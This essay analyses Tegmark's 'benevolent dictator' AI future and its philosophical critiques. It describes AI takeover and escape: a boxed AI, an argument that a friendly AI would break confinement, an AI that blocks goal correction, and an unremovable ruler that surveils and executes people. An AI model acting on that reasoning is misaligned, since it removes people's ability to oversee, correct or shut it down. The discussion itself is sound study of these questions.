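# The benevolent dictator scenario in Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

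## What the scenario is and where it comes from

The benevolent dictator is an imagined future in which a single artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human, rules the world. Everybody knows that a machine is in charge. It watches everyone all the time, enforces strict rules and punishes people who break them, with penalties that include execution. It also aims to give people good lives and is very good at doing so. Poverty and disease are gone, nobody has to work, and most people approve of the arrangement.

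The physicist Max Tegmark describes the benevolent dictator scenario in chapter 5 of *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book about the long-term future of AI. Tegmark works at MIT and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has tried since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The book's title refers to the third of three stages of life. In the first, evolution shapes both an organism's body and its behaviour. In the second, which humans have reached, bodies still evolve but minds acquire much of their "software" by learning. Life 3.0 would also design its own hardware, as an AI could.

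A few of Tegmark's definitions matter for what follows. Intelligence is the ability to accomplish complex goals, whatever those goals are. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond human level. Friendly AI, a term he takes from the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is superintelligence whose goals are aligned with ours. The dictator AI is friendly in this technical sense: it looks after people because it wants to, and nobody has to keep it locked up. (Whether a ruler that executes people is friendly in the everyday sense is another matter.)

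### Twelve futures and seven questions

Chapter 5 presents scenarios for what might follow the race to build human-level AI. Tegmark intends them to help readers work out what future they want, not to forecast what will happen. At the end of chapter 4 he calls "what will happen" a trick question. He argues that it would make sense to ask this if a technologically superior alien civilisation were about to arrive, because people would probably have no influence over the outcome. But people would have a great deal of influence over a superior civilisation they built themselves, so they should ask what they want. Tegmark chose the scenarios to span a wide range, and he says that the list isn't exhaustive and that many entries lack detail. The benevolent dictator scenario is a sketch a few pages long, and showing that it's unlikely wouldn't settle whether anyone should want it.

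Before the scenarios come seven questions. Tegmark recommends jotting down tentative answers, reading the chapter, and then checking whether you've changed your mind. Paraphrased, they are:

1. Do you want there to be superintelligence?
2. Do you want humans to go on existing, to give way to something else, to become cyborgs (humans whose bodies machinery has enhanced), or to live on as uploads (human minds running as software)?
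3. Who should be in charge, people or machines?
4. Should AIs have conscious experiences?
5. Should the aim be as much positive experience as possible, or as little suffering as possible, or is it better to set no such aim?
6. Do you want life to spread into the cosmos?
7. Do you want a civilisation with a purpose that you sympathise with, or is it fine if future life forms seem content while they pursue goals you find banal?

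Some of these questions have definite answers in the benevolent dictator scenario: superintelligence exists, humans still exist, the machine is in control, and life contains a lot of pleasure and not much suffering. Tegmark's description doesn't settle whether the dictator AI is conscious, and it covers only life on Earth. The last question is awkward for this scenario because the dictator AI is good at supplying contentment.

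*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) is a one-page summary of all twelve futures for the Future of Life Institute, in nearly Tegmark's own wording. The table below is even shorter and follows the grouping Tegmark gives at the end of the chapter.

| Group | Scenario | In a phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans and superintelligence coexist | Libertarian utopia | Property rights keep the peace among humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences |
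| | Benevolent dictator | One AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
| | Protector god | A hidden AI looks after people and lets them feel in control |
| | Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use the technology it produces |
| | Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals |
| Something prevents superintelligence | Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property, guarantee everyone an income and have little incentive to build it |
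| | Gatekeeper | One superintelligence exists only to stop the creation of another |
| | 1984 | A human-led surveillance state bans the research |
| | Reversion | Humanity returns to pre-technological life |
| Humanity goes extinct | Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of humans |
| | Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs |
| | Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself off by other means first |

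Within the coexistence group, the enslaved god is the only AI that leaves people in peace because they force it to. Tegmark counts the other four as friendly AI. He includes the zookeeper among them, which suggests that an AI can be friendly in his sense without treating people well.

### How the dictator AI comes to power

The benevolent dictator scenario is one possible ending to a story that Tegmark tells in the prelude of *Life 3.0* and analyzes in chapter 4.

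In the story, a team inside a technology company, the Omegas, secretly builds an AI called Prometheus. At first Prometheus lags far behind people in many areas, but the Omegas have focused on making it good at programming AI systems. They expect a machine with that skill to improve itself, with each version better at the job than the last. The mathematician Irving Good predicted this in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". The Omegas launch Prometheus at 9 a.m. on a Friday. By 10 a.m. it has redesigned itself once. By 2 p.m. version 5.0 has far exceeded the team's performance benchmarks, and by nightfall version 10.0 is earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The money doubles every eight hours until it reaches about a million dollars a day, at which point further growth would attract attention.

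The Omegas then turn money into power. Prometheus makes films and series for a media company that takes in over $100 million a day after three months. It also produces inventions, which front companies patent and sell. Next, the Omegas launch free news channels without advertising, which become the most trusted in the world. About two years in, the channels start to defuse old conflicts and build support for tax cuts, free trade, open borders and smaller government. Companies that the Omegas secretly own take over the social services that states are dropping, and an alliance of these companies gradually becomes a world government in all but name. Throughout, the Omegas keep Prometheus "boxed", with no internet connection and no output except messages and documents sent to a computer they control. At the end of the prelude, a handful of people rule the world with a superintelligence's help,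 and Tegmark leaves open what they want to do with their power.

The dictator scenario starts when the Omegas give up that power. They figure out how to make Prometheus want a flourishing human society, then hand control to it. Tegmark tells this only in chapter 5, in a single retrospective sentence. Chapter 4 briefly mentions a version in which the Omegas free Prometheus on purpose, confident that its goals match theirs and will keep matching as it improves itself. Tegmark doesn't describe the handover or say whether anyone else had a part in the decision. He also leaves out how the public found out. The Omegas ruled in secret and the dictator AI doesn't, so somebody must have told the public at some point.

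The same story leads to the protector god scenario if Prometheus takes over and then hides, erasing people's knowledge that it exists. It leads to the enslaved god scenario if the Omegas never free Prometheus and it never escapes.

An argument in Chapter 4 bears on why the Omegas would hand over control at all, although Tegmark uses it to explain why an AI would try to escape. In it, a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except you, and a group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and asked you to help humanity flourish. They won't let you out to show them how to plant food, because they fear you won't go back in. You can't write them instructions until you've taught them to read. You'd try to get out because you share their goal. If Prometheus's goal is to help humanity flourish as fast as possible, it is in the same position with the Omegas.

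This makes the handover look sensible, because confinement wastes most of what a friendly superintelligence could do. But it also implies that a Prometheus with this goal would probably try to take control whether or not the Omegas agreed. If Tegmark is right about that, it's unclear how much choice they have.

### Why there is only one ruler

The Omega story and its variants all involve a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it in days rather than decades. They also end in what Tegmark calls a unipolar outcome, in which a single entity controls Earth. He credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others, with pointing out that a fast takeoff makes a unipolar outcome easier.

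The Omegas got rich because no competitor had anything like Prometheus. If rival companies had owned software that could do the same online tasks, the price of those tasks would have dropped to almost nothing, and so would the Omegas' profits. A takeoff that lasts decades gives rivals time to catch up.

If machine intelligence *I* grows at a rate proportional to its current level, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, then it doubles every (ln 2)/*k*. If two competing projects follow the same curve and one is thirty days behind, the leader is ahead by about 6% when the doubling time is one year, and by a factor of 2³⁰, or roughly a billion, when it is one day.

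Tegmark says that which of these worlds we'd be in depends largely on whether each improvement needs only new software, which takes seconds to hours, or also new hardware, which takes months or years. The Omegas had made up for poor early software with vast amounts of hardware, so Prometheus could go through many doublings by rewriting its code. The cost of running the AI matters too. An AI that does human-level work for $1 million an hour won't set off an explosion, since human programmers can improve it more cheaply. The explosion begins once the AI's cost falls far below their wages.

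None of this shows that a fast takeoff will happen. Tegmark found well-known researchers on both sides and concluded that we don't know. A slow takeoff makes a world of many competing powers more likely and leaves the benevolent dictator no obvious way to take power. But Tegmark thinks a single power could last once it is in place. He suggests that even with present technology, a unipolar world would probably be a stable Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by changing only its own strategy.

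A message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and come back, which is a long time for a fast computer. A planet-wide AI would therefore have to leave many decisions to its local parts, and it would need a way to make sure none of them revolted.

### What the Omegas must already have solved

"Figuring out how to make it want a flourishing human society" involves an enormous amount of work. In chapter 7, Tegmark splits the task into three problems: making an AI learn human goals, adopt them, and retain them.

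Learning what people want is hard because they leave most of it unsaid. If you ask a self-driving car to get you to the airport as fast as possible and it takes you literally, you'll arrive chased by helicopters and covered in vomit. An AI has to work out the unstated preferences, for instance by watching what people choose in many situations.

An AI can know your goals without sharing them, just as, in Tegmark's comparison, you can know what a politician wants and still dislike that politician. The time for installing goals may also be short, because the AI at first isn't smart enough to understand them and later is powerful enough to stop you from changing the ones it has. Children spend years between these stages, but Prometheus might spend only hours or days. In this scenario, the fast takeoff that puts one AI in charge of everything also leaves the least time to make that AI friendly.

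Tegmark considers goal retention the hardest of the three. According to a well-known argument, an AI will automatically protect its goals, because a future version with different goals wouldn't pursue what it wants now. Tegmark isn't convinced. As an AI gets smarter, it also understands the world better, and it may discover that its old goals were misguided or even undefined. He asks readers to imagine being a robot that ants have built to share their goals and help them make bigger anthills. Would they still devote their lives to anthills once they reached human-level understanding? The worry is especially serious for a dictator AI, because nobody can correct it after the handover.

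In 2017 Tegmark judged all three problems unsolved, and wasn't sure that the third could be solved at all. The scenario assumes that all three have been solved. Tegmark treats whose goals the AI should have as a separate, ethical question, and in the scenario the people who built the AI settle it for everyone. He credits them with some foresight because they didn't tell the AI to maximise self-reported happiness, which it could have done by putting everyone on a morphine drip. Its task is to work out what utopia would look like given the preferences that evolution has left in human genes, using a "subtle and complex" definition of flourishing that Tegmark doesn't spell out.

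### The security bracelet

The dictator AI's main instrument of control, a bracelet, comes from a much darker part of *Life 3.0*. In the chapter 4 section "Totalitarianism", Tegmark supposes that the CEO in charge of the Omegas has long-term goals like Hitler's or Stalin's, or starts with noble goals that power corrupts. The CEO already has a perfect surveillance state because Prometheus can read every email, listen to every phone call and watch every surveillance camera. He adds the bracelet to make it a perfect police state.

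Everybody has to wear a security bracelet. The official excuse is fighting crime and terrorism and rescuing people in medical emergencies. The bracelet does what a smartwatch does, and it continuously uploads the wearer's position, state of health and any conversations within earshot. If someone tries to remove or disable it without authorisation, it injects a lethal toxin into the forearm. For lesser offences, it delivers electric shocks or chemicals that cause paralysis or pain.

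In Tegmark's example, two people are in the same place, one cries for help, and the motion sensors in their bracelets register the movements of a fight. Prometheus promptly disables the attacker with crippling pain, then keeps them unconscious until help arrives. This removes much of the need for a police force. It also removes a safeguard, because human officers may refuse an order to kill every member of some demographic group, whereas the automated system would carry it out. Tegmark thinks the people of such a state would find it virtually impossible to overthrow.

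In the benevolent dictatorship, everybody wears this same bracelet or a more convenient implanted version, but an AI that wants people to flourish now controls it. The AI can use it to watch, punish, sedate or execute anyone in real time.

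## How the AI governs: sectors, rules and punishments

The dictator AI has to work out what utopia would look like for people with evolved preferences, and then build it. Self-reported happiness would be easier to measure, but a superintelligence maximizing it would look for the simplest way to raise it, which could mean putting everyone on a morphine drip.

So the dictator AI has a richer target, although *Life 3.0* isn't entirely consistent about what that target is. Tegmark first says that the rules are meant to maximise the AI's "model of human happiness", and soon afterwards he describes a complex definition of flourishing. On both descriptions, the AI decides what counts as a good life. Evolved preferences don't settle this on their own, because people evolved to want status and revenge as well as friendship, so the AI has to decide how much of each belongs in a utopia.

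### Should a superintelligence settle ethics for itself?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objects to Bostrom's hope that an AI could find a better morality than ours. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Davis argues that letting an AI look for one is unnecessary, because an AI that follows ordinary human morality already won't exterminate or enslave us. He also calls it very dangerous, because the AI might agree with the King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels* that humans are odious vermin, and replace us with a worthier species. Even if the true theory of morality required this, Davis thinks we'd be entitled to resist. He would feel safer with an AI guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that works out morality for itself.

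Davis instead suggests a minimum standard, which is to pick some admirable people who have died and tell the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the AI can't manipulate their preferences. The dictator AI might well fail this test, since it's hard to think of a group of admirable dead people who would mostly have accepted a bracelet that can execute its wearer.

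Bostrom worries that an AI with a fixed moral code would preserve its makers' mistakes. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) ask what would have happened if Archimedes had built a long-lasting artificial mind with the moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. We probably have moral blind spots too, and we can't list them. Making the AI's values drift at random wouldn't help, since most random changes to an ethical code are foolish. They therefore ask what strategy you'd want Archimedes to follow if you couldn't tell him what he was getting wrong. They want an AI that could tell moral progress from mere change, but they don't claim to know how to build one.

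The Archimedes example is a serious problem for Davis's claim about 1700. The morality of 1700 allowed the Atlantic slave trade, so whether an AI guided by it would enslave "us" depends on who we are. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky have a problem too, because people would struggle to tell an AI's moral discovery from its moral mistake. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose reply to Davis, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, raises a version of this. It points out that if you ask an AI for the answer to morality, you need some way to know that it's being honest. You'd have to solve much of the problem before you could trust the AI's help with it.

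Davis also wants any such machine to have an off switch that it can't block. Nobody can switch off the dictator AI, so a mistake of either kind could last forever.

The dictator AI is somewhere between these positions. Its makers fixed the starting point, human preferences, and left it to work out what follows from them. That leaves open what to do when people's preferences conflict. Yudkowsky has proposed an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, but only where those wishes agree. The dictator AI runs everything, so it can't stay out of conflicts. Instead, it gives conflicting ways of life separate territories.

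### The sectors

The dictator AI has divided Earth into sectors, and people choose where to live. Tegmark lists nine as examples:

- **Knowledge:** The AI teaches you as much as you're able to learn, partly through virtual reality. If you like, it will lead you close to a beautiful result and let you discover the rest.
- **Art:** People make, share and enjoy music, literature and other creative work.
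- **Hedonistic:** Locals call this the party sector. It offers food, intimacy and wild fun.
- **Pious:** There are many of these, for different religions, and the AI strictly enforces each religion's rules.
- **Wildlife:** This has beaches, lakes, mountains and fjords.
- **Traditional:** You can grow your own food and live off the land, without the famine and disease that used to come with it.
- **Gaming:** The AI supplies extraordinary computer games.
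- **Virtual:** You explore virtual worlds through neural implants while the AI feeds, washes and exercises your body.
- **Prison:** Rule-breakers go here for retraining, unless the AI executes them on the spot.

There is also a Libertarian Sector, whose residents are proud of having no local rules. Other sectors have themes that people today wouldn't understand.

Most of the sectors on this list are places to do things, but a pious sector is a community with a shared idea of how everyone in it should behave. Leaving one might mean leaving your family, which would make it harder to leave than a gaming sector.

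### Universal and local rules

Universal rules apply in every sector. Tegmark's examples are bans on harming other people, making weapons and trying to create a rival superintelligence. The last ban also keeps the dictator AI in power, since only another superintelligence would have much chance of overthrowing it.

Local rules apply in addition to the universal rules and encode the values of a particular sector. The prison sector and some of the religious sectors have the most. The Libertarian Sector has none, but its residents still live under the universal rules and wear the bracelet.

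Only the AI may punish anyone, even for breaking a local rule. A human who punished another human would be harming them, and that would break a universal rule. So a religious community can keep its moral code, but it can't run its own prison. The AI enforces the code on its behalf, whether or not the AI thinks the code is any good. (The no-harm rule evidently doesn't bind the AI, which jails and kills people.)

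If you break a local rule, the AI lets you choose between the prescribed punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. You'll pick whichever is less bad for you, so local law can't punish you more harshly than banishment would. Somebody who arrived last week loses almost nothing by leaving, so even a long sentence hardly threatens them. Leaving may be an enormous loss for somebody whose parents, children and friends all live in the sector, so the same rule is much harsher for them.

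This choice isn't available to people in the prison sector. Tegmark also doesn't say which offences lead to instant execution, and it's not obvious why the AI needs executions at all. A standard argument for severe punishments is that criminals often aren't caught. If it takes an average penalty of 100 units to deter a potential offender, and the police catch one offender in ten, the penalty has to be 1,000 units. If the AI catches everyone, 100 is enough. It can also sedate an attacker before they do much harm. A ruler with these powers should be able to keep order with unusually mild punishments, and Tegmark doesn't explain why this one uses severe ones.

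### Three cases

Tegmark's first example is a person who studies hard in the knowledge sector for a week, learning fundamental physics that the AI has worked out. They party in the hedonistic sector on Saturday and Sunday, then take a short beach holiday in the wildlife sector. Hypersonic transport makes the trips quick. This person can easily use the right to leave, but it matters little to them because nobody was stopping them from doing what they wanted.

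In another example, two women become romantically involved in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. The AI lets them choose between going to jail and leaving the sector forever. They're better off than many people in their position today because they're guaranteed somewhere to go. But they're worse off in one way, because the AI hears everything they say and they can't hide their relationship from it, as couples living under such laws today sometimes can.

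Tegmark says that if the women leave, they'll never meet their old friends again unless the friends leave too. It isn't clear why, since everyone else in the sector is free to travel and a friend could presumably join them at the beach for a weekend. If that's allowed, banishment is a milder punishment than Tegmark suggests. If the sector can forbid its members to see people it has banished, local rules can restrict travel, and the right to move around is weaker than it seemed.

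The rule survives in either case. The people with the most reason to argue against it are in jail or in another sector, and those who remain are more likely to agree with it. If this goes on long enough, the sector may lose everyone who could have persuaded the others to change the rule. Archimedes' problem then recurs on a smaller scale, because the AI's makers told it to value today's human diversity, which includes moral codes that might otherwise have improved.

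The third case is a child born in a strict sector. The AI gives all children a basic education, wherever they're born. It teaches them about humanity as a whole and tells them that they may visit other sectors and move there. Without these lessons, a community could keep its children from leaving by never telling them about anywhere else.

The lessons also mean that the AI isn't neutral between ways of life, because no sector lets parents fully act on the belief that a good upbringing protects children from outside influences. Knowing that you're allowed to leave doesn't make leaving easy, either. A fourteen-year-old who wants to leave a pious sector may know all about the alternatives and still be unable to face losing their family. Tegmark doesn't say how old a child must be to move without their parents, or who would look after them.

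### The merits

Nobody is poor. The AI can repair human bodies with nanotechnology, so nobody has to worry about disease. It has also developed recreational drugs that don't cause addiction or hangovers. There is almost no crime, and many sectors have spectacular architecture. Tegmark says each sector is happier than today's technology would allow.

Most of the scenario's benefits come from the AI's inventions, and they would be just as good if someone else distributed those inventions. The low crime rate depends more directly on the dictatorship because it relies on watching everyone. The sector system, which Tegmark says helps to deal with incompatible values, also depends more directly on the dictatorship.

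Tegmark also concludes that if someone in this world suffers, it's "out of their own free choice". That seems too strong. The two women chose between jail and exile, but they had no say in being limited to those options.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a world of separate communities before Tegmark did. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) mainly defends a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. Nozick worried that this might seem "pale and unexciting", so he turned to utopian thought for inspiration. He concluded that the part of utopian thought worth saving is the structure of the minimal state, because people want different things and a minimal state leaves them free to set up the communities they like.

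Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* notes that some of those communities would be highly illiberal. The state's role is to stop communities from attacking each other and to protect everyone's right to leave. The dictator AI does both, but it also designs the communities, carries out their punishments and teaches their children.

Nozick contrasts two ways of shaping a society. A design device builds a society from a plan, while a filter device starts with many candidates and eliminates the ones that fail. Nozick's framework relies heavily on filtering, because people try out communities and those that nobody likes lose their members. In Tegmark's scenario, the dictator AI designs the sectors itself. Residents can choose between them, but Tegmark doesn't say that they can found new ones. Filtering makes most sense when nobody knows enough to design a good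 society. A superintelligence might know enough, which is probably the best argument for Tegmark's version.

The argument is weaker if the AI gets something wrong. Nozick's model draws on an idea from economics called the core. An arrangement is in the core if no group could do better by breaking away. If *x*ᵢ is what person *i* gets, and *v*(*S*) is the most that a group *S* could get by itself, measured in a common unit, then the arrangement is in the core when

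Σ *x*ᵢ (over everyone in *S*) ≥ *v*(*S*), for every possible group *S*.

In Nozick's world, a community that treats some of its members badly risks losing them to a new community of their own, which gives it a reason to treat them better. Under the dictator AI, a group can leave its sector but can't leave the AI's rule, so it doesn't matter how well the group could do by itself.

Children pose a harder problem for Nozick than for Tegmark. They don't choose the community they're born in, and an illiberal community may not want them to hear about the others. Somebody has to make sure they do, and it's unclear whether a minimal state could require this and remain minimal. Nozick never responded to the many critics of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. Tegmark's dictator AI can require that children be taught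 about other communities, because nothing limits its power.

### Yampolskiy's personal universes

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) takes separation much further in *Personal Universes*. He divides the problem of aligning AI with human values into three parts: finding out what each person values, combining everyone's values, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that the first part has a solution and sets the third aside. Combining everyone's values may be impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposes skipping that step. Each person would instead get their own simulated universe, which a superintelligent AI would keep adjusting to suit them.

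In your universe you could be a king or a slave, and you could undo things you regretted. The other inhabitants could be characters with no inner life. Two people could share a universe if they found values both could accept, but it would suit each of them less well than a universe of their own, so Yampolskiy wants them to have a "divorce" option. The two women in Tegmark's example could live together without any neighbours to object, and their former neighbours could live in worlds where everybody seems to follow the rules.

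Yampolskiy's proposal still requires a central power, a superintelligence that serves as the "operating system" of the real world and divides resources between the simulations. He lists this as an area of concern. He also says one advantage is that an AI's failure would damage only one simulated universe. That might be true of an AI that runs a single universe, but every universe depends on the operating system. The operating system would have as much power over people as the dictator AI has, even without bracelets.

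Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best if people forgot they were in a simulation. In a famous thought experiment in his book, Nozick imagined something similar, a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. He thought we'd have reason not to plug in, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we're doing them. Yampolskiy leaves open how living in a "fake" world would affect people, even if they couldn't tell it was fake.

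### Does separation settle moral conflict?

Yampolskiy says his proposal is strictly better for everyone except agents who want other agents' values to be less well satisfied. He has in mind people with extreme preferences, who might try to sabotage other universes. But the exception also covers anyone who thinks a practice is seriously wrong, because they want everyone to stop doing it, including people who live far away and enjoy it.

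Separate sectors work well when people disagree about how to spend their own lives, such as when one person wants silence and another wants parties. They don't work when one person thinks another is wronging somebody. An abolitionist wouldn't have been content to let slavery continue in its own sector, and a simulated world without slaves would only have made them falsely believe that slavery had ended.

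The dictator AI would stop slavery, because the universal rules forbid harming other people. But somebody has to decide what counts as harm and who counts as a person. If a fetus is a person, for example, abortion presumably breaks the no-harm rule and the AI should ban it everywhere. If it isn't, each sector can make its own rule. The AI can't leave abortion to the sectors without first rejecting the view that it is murder, and people who hold that view will object just as much when it happens in another sector.

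## Who is dissatisfied under the AI's rule, and why

Several groups are discontented in the *Life 3.0* scenario, including people who think that another sector permits murder. Many residents feel moral outrage at what goes on in other sectors, worry that their children will move there, and long to impose their own moral code everywhere. But if fifty sectors want to impose incompatible codes, at least forty-nine will be disappointed. A group that doesn't know whose code would win therefore has good reason to settle for a territory of its own.

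The worry about children is harder to answer, because over time more and more people move to the sectors that supply almost any experience they want. Suppose a fifth of each generation leaves a pious sector for good, nobody moves in, and each couple has two children. After ten generations, the sector has about 11% of its original population. The Amish lose some of their young people but keep growing because they have large families. The dictator AI practises population control, so a pious sector may not be able to offset its losses this way.

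Some groups resent population control because they want to have as many children as they like. The AI's defence is that even slow growth would eventually overcrowd the Earth. If eight billion people increased by 1% a year, there would be about 170 trillion after a thousand years, slightly more than one for every square metre of land. But growth might stop by itself, since Tegmark notes elsewhere in the chapter that birth rates can fall when people are educated, entertained and busy, as in Japan and Germany. If most people want few children, the AI could let the rest have six. It couldn't simply give large families their own sector, because the children would be free to leave and the crowding would spread.

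Gun enthusiasts hate the ban on making and using weapons. The bracelets protect people from attackers better than guns would, and the gaming sector presumably offers excellent shooting. The AI provides no substitute for guns as a defence against tyranny, though guns would be useless against the AI anyway.

Some scientists dislike the ban on building their own superintelligence. The AI has a better argument here. Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview with Bostrom, covers his "vulnerable world hypothesis", which compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are good and grey ones are mixed, but a black one would end life on Earth. A rival superintelligence might be a black ball, and if one careless laboratory is enough to draw it, somebody has to watch all the laboratories. Bostrom once imagined a surveillance device that everyone wears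 around the neck, and named it the "freedom tag" to emphasise how Orwellian it was. He instinctively sides with the punks against the state, but he's undecided about monitoring on this scale because he doesn't know what would make the future go best.

The ban is also bad for people who don't want to build anything, because if the dictator AI has made a mistake, a second superintelligence may be the only thing that could find it.

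### The silent dissenter

Other residents wish that humans had more freedom to shape their society, but they keep this to themselves because they know it would be suicidal to challenge the AI. Some of them may think that humans should run human affairs, even if they'd do it worse. These residents would want a say even though one vote among eight billion almost never changes anything and the AI probably knows what people want better than an election could reveal.

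Their silence makes it hard to know how many of them there are. Tegmark states that most people think the dictatorship is a good thing, and as the author he can stipulate that. Somebody living there would have trouble checking it. If a share *a* of people sincerely approve, and a share *s* of the rest hide their disapproval, then apparent approval is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*.

The more people fear a ruler, the less reliably its apparent approval measures its real support. An apparent approval of 90% could mean that 90% sincerely approve and everyone else complains openly, or that half approve and four-fifths of the rest keep quiet.

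Dissenters can't tell how many others agree with them, so each may feel almost alone. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that current or near-term AI tools could probably analyse what everybody says and writes and work out what they think of the government. The dictator AI can do this too, so it alone may know how popular it is.

None of the universal rules Tegmark mentions forbids criticism, and an AI that wants people to flourish might welcome it. It could promise never to punish anyone for complaining. But people would have to trust that promise with their lives, and those with the most serious complaints are probably the least likely to trust it.

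The silent dissenters are also a counterexample to Tegmark's remark that anyone who suffers does so by choice. He says this because the AI meets everyone's material needs and offers many paths to happiness. But the dissenters are unhappy about something that is the same in every sector, so moving doesn't help. Perhaps the AI could offer them a drug that removes the wish for a say, but if refusing it made their suffering voluntary, then offering everyone a morphine drip would make all suffering voluntary.

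### Is a kind master still a master?

On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, the contented residents are no freer than the dissenters. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says someone dominates you in a choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will. They might remove an option, replace it, mislead you about it or threaten to do one of these things. They dominate you even if they never use this power and you don't know they have it. You're free if nobody dominates you in the choices that matter for living well in your society.

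In the Persuasion interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit illustrates this with an example from ancient Rome of a slave whose master was so gentle and gullible that the slave could do almost anything. The Romans still considered the slave unfree, because the slave could act only as long as the master allowed it. Pettit's test of whether people have enough protection is whether they can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. The silent dissenters can't do this with the AI, and neither can anyone else, because they all wear the same bracelet.

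The right to move between sectors doesn't solve the problem. Pettit distinguishes three powers a state might have over its citizens: keeping them in its territory, treating similar people differently, and choosing whatever laws it likes. A right to leave deals only with the first, and the AI's subjects don't even have that right, because every sector belongs to the AI.

Pettit's remedy is for citizens to share control of the state through elections, courts, protest and a constitution. If the state then decides to build a prison near your home, you should have good reason to think this was tough luck and not the result of ill will. A couple whom the dictator AI refuses a third child might also have good reason to think their refusal was tough luck, since the AI wishes them well. But they would be relying on the AI's character, and Pettit wants people to be able to rely on a system they help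 to control.

Critics have objected that if the people can control the state, they collectively dominate each citizen. If that were right, everyone would have a master under any government, not just under the AI's. Pettit answers that voters can act together only through set procedures, such as electing a legislature, and that none of these lets them target an individual at will. This is a good answer for individuals but a weaker one for an unpopular minority, which a legislature can easily harm.

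Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's account to argue that making a superintelligence friendly wouldn't keep us free. He thinks power is compatible with freedom only if people can challenge it and, in the end, overthrow it. He also expects people to pander to a superintelligence, much as dogs try to please their owners. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," he writes. Tegmark similarly says the dictator AI has turned Earth into "a highly enriched zoo environment".

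Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that this argument would also count against God, since even a perfectly good God could interfere with us at any time and we couldn't prevent it. Anyone who would like God to exist therefore has to reject part of the argument. Luck rejects the assumption that we should want as much freedom as possible. In Luck's example, a decadent humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a threat. An AI that can never act against our interests lets this happen, while an AI that can act against them stops it. Luck thinks the second AI is better, and I expect most readers to agree.

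The example shows that having something in power over us can be good, but it doesn't justify everything the dictator AI does with its power. Luck's acceptable ruler would leave people as free as possible and interfere only when doing so was right. It presumably wouldn't jail two women for a relationship because their neighbours disapproved. Luck also compares such a ruler to parents, who have to dominate their children to some extent. Unlike children, though, the dictator AI's subjects never outgrow its control.

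The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks people's clearest objection is instead to ranking below another person. If so, being ruled by a machine may be less bad than being ruled by a human, because a machine isn't a person.

The AI also greatly reduces domination between people. Pettit worries about bosses who can fire their workers at will, but nobody in Tegmark's world needs a job. If a husband turns violent, his bracelet can stop him. Someone who lives in fear of a boss or a husband today might gain more freedom than they lose.

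Sparrow accepts that we might in some circumstances be right to become an AI's pets, but thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. Ending disease and poverty would be a spectacular benefit, and it would be hard to tell the parents of a dying child that they should turn it down to avoid having a master. However, people would be depending on the AI to keep its current goals.

### Human dictators and uncorrectable mistakes

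One economic argument against human benevolent dictators hardly applies to the dictator AI, which invented the technology that ended poverty. The economist William Easterly argues that the evidence doesn't support the idea that autocrats produce more growth than democratic leaders. Leaders generally have no measurable effect on growth, and autocrats take the credit for growth that would have happened anyway.

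A human dictator has to keep soldiers and officials loyal, often by letting them steal. The AI doesn't need them, and it has no family to enrich. It also doesn't die, so a cruel heir can't replace it. But many bad dictatorships have ended or softened when the dictator died, and the AI's rule can't end or soften that way.

The economist Mancur Olson compared some dictators to ranchers, who protect their cattle because they profit from them. The dictator AI doesn't need anything from people, so it has no reason to exploit them, but its only reason to look after them is its goal.

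Leaving something essential out of that goal can do far more harm than weighting its parts slightly wrong. As a toy model, suppose that a good life requires comfort, *c*, and control over your own affairs, *s*. The AI divides its effort between them, so *c* + *s* = 1, and welfare is √(*cs*), which is highest when the split is equal. If the AI overrates comfort and chooses *c* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.4, people lose only 2% of the welfare they could have had. If its definition of a good life leaves out control, it chooses *c* = 1 and *s* = 0, and welfare falls to zero.

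In Tegmark's world, people who notice that something is missing keep quiet, and nobody could force the AI to listen if they spoke up. Under most governments, they could at least try to change things. Sparrow points out that locking in the AI's motives from the start would increase the risk. It would help if the AI treated its definition of flourishing as uncertain, because it would then have a reason to look for the silent dissenters, whereas an AI that was sure of its definition might decide that they needed treatment.

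### Always getting what you want

The last group of unhappy residents suggests that the AI may have left something out. Tegmark first says that most people find their lives highly fulfilling and meaningful. A few pages later, he writes that many regret always getting what they want and find their lives pleasant but ultimately meaningless. Both could be true if the boredom takes a long time to set in, but an AI with a subtle definition of flourishing should have anticipated it.

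Tegmark draws on the "New Heaven" in Julian Barnes's novel *A History of the World in 10½ Chapters* (1989). Unlike a traditional heaven, it gives people what they desire rather than what they deserve. Barnes's protagonist spends eons on food, golf and sex with celebrities, then gets bored and asks to be annihilated. Tegmark says that many people under the dictator AI meet a similar fate.

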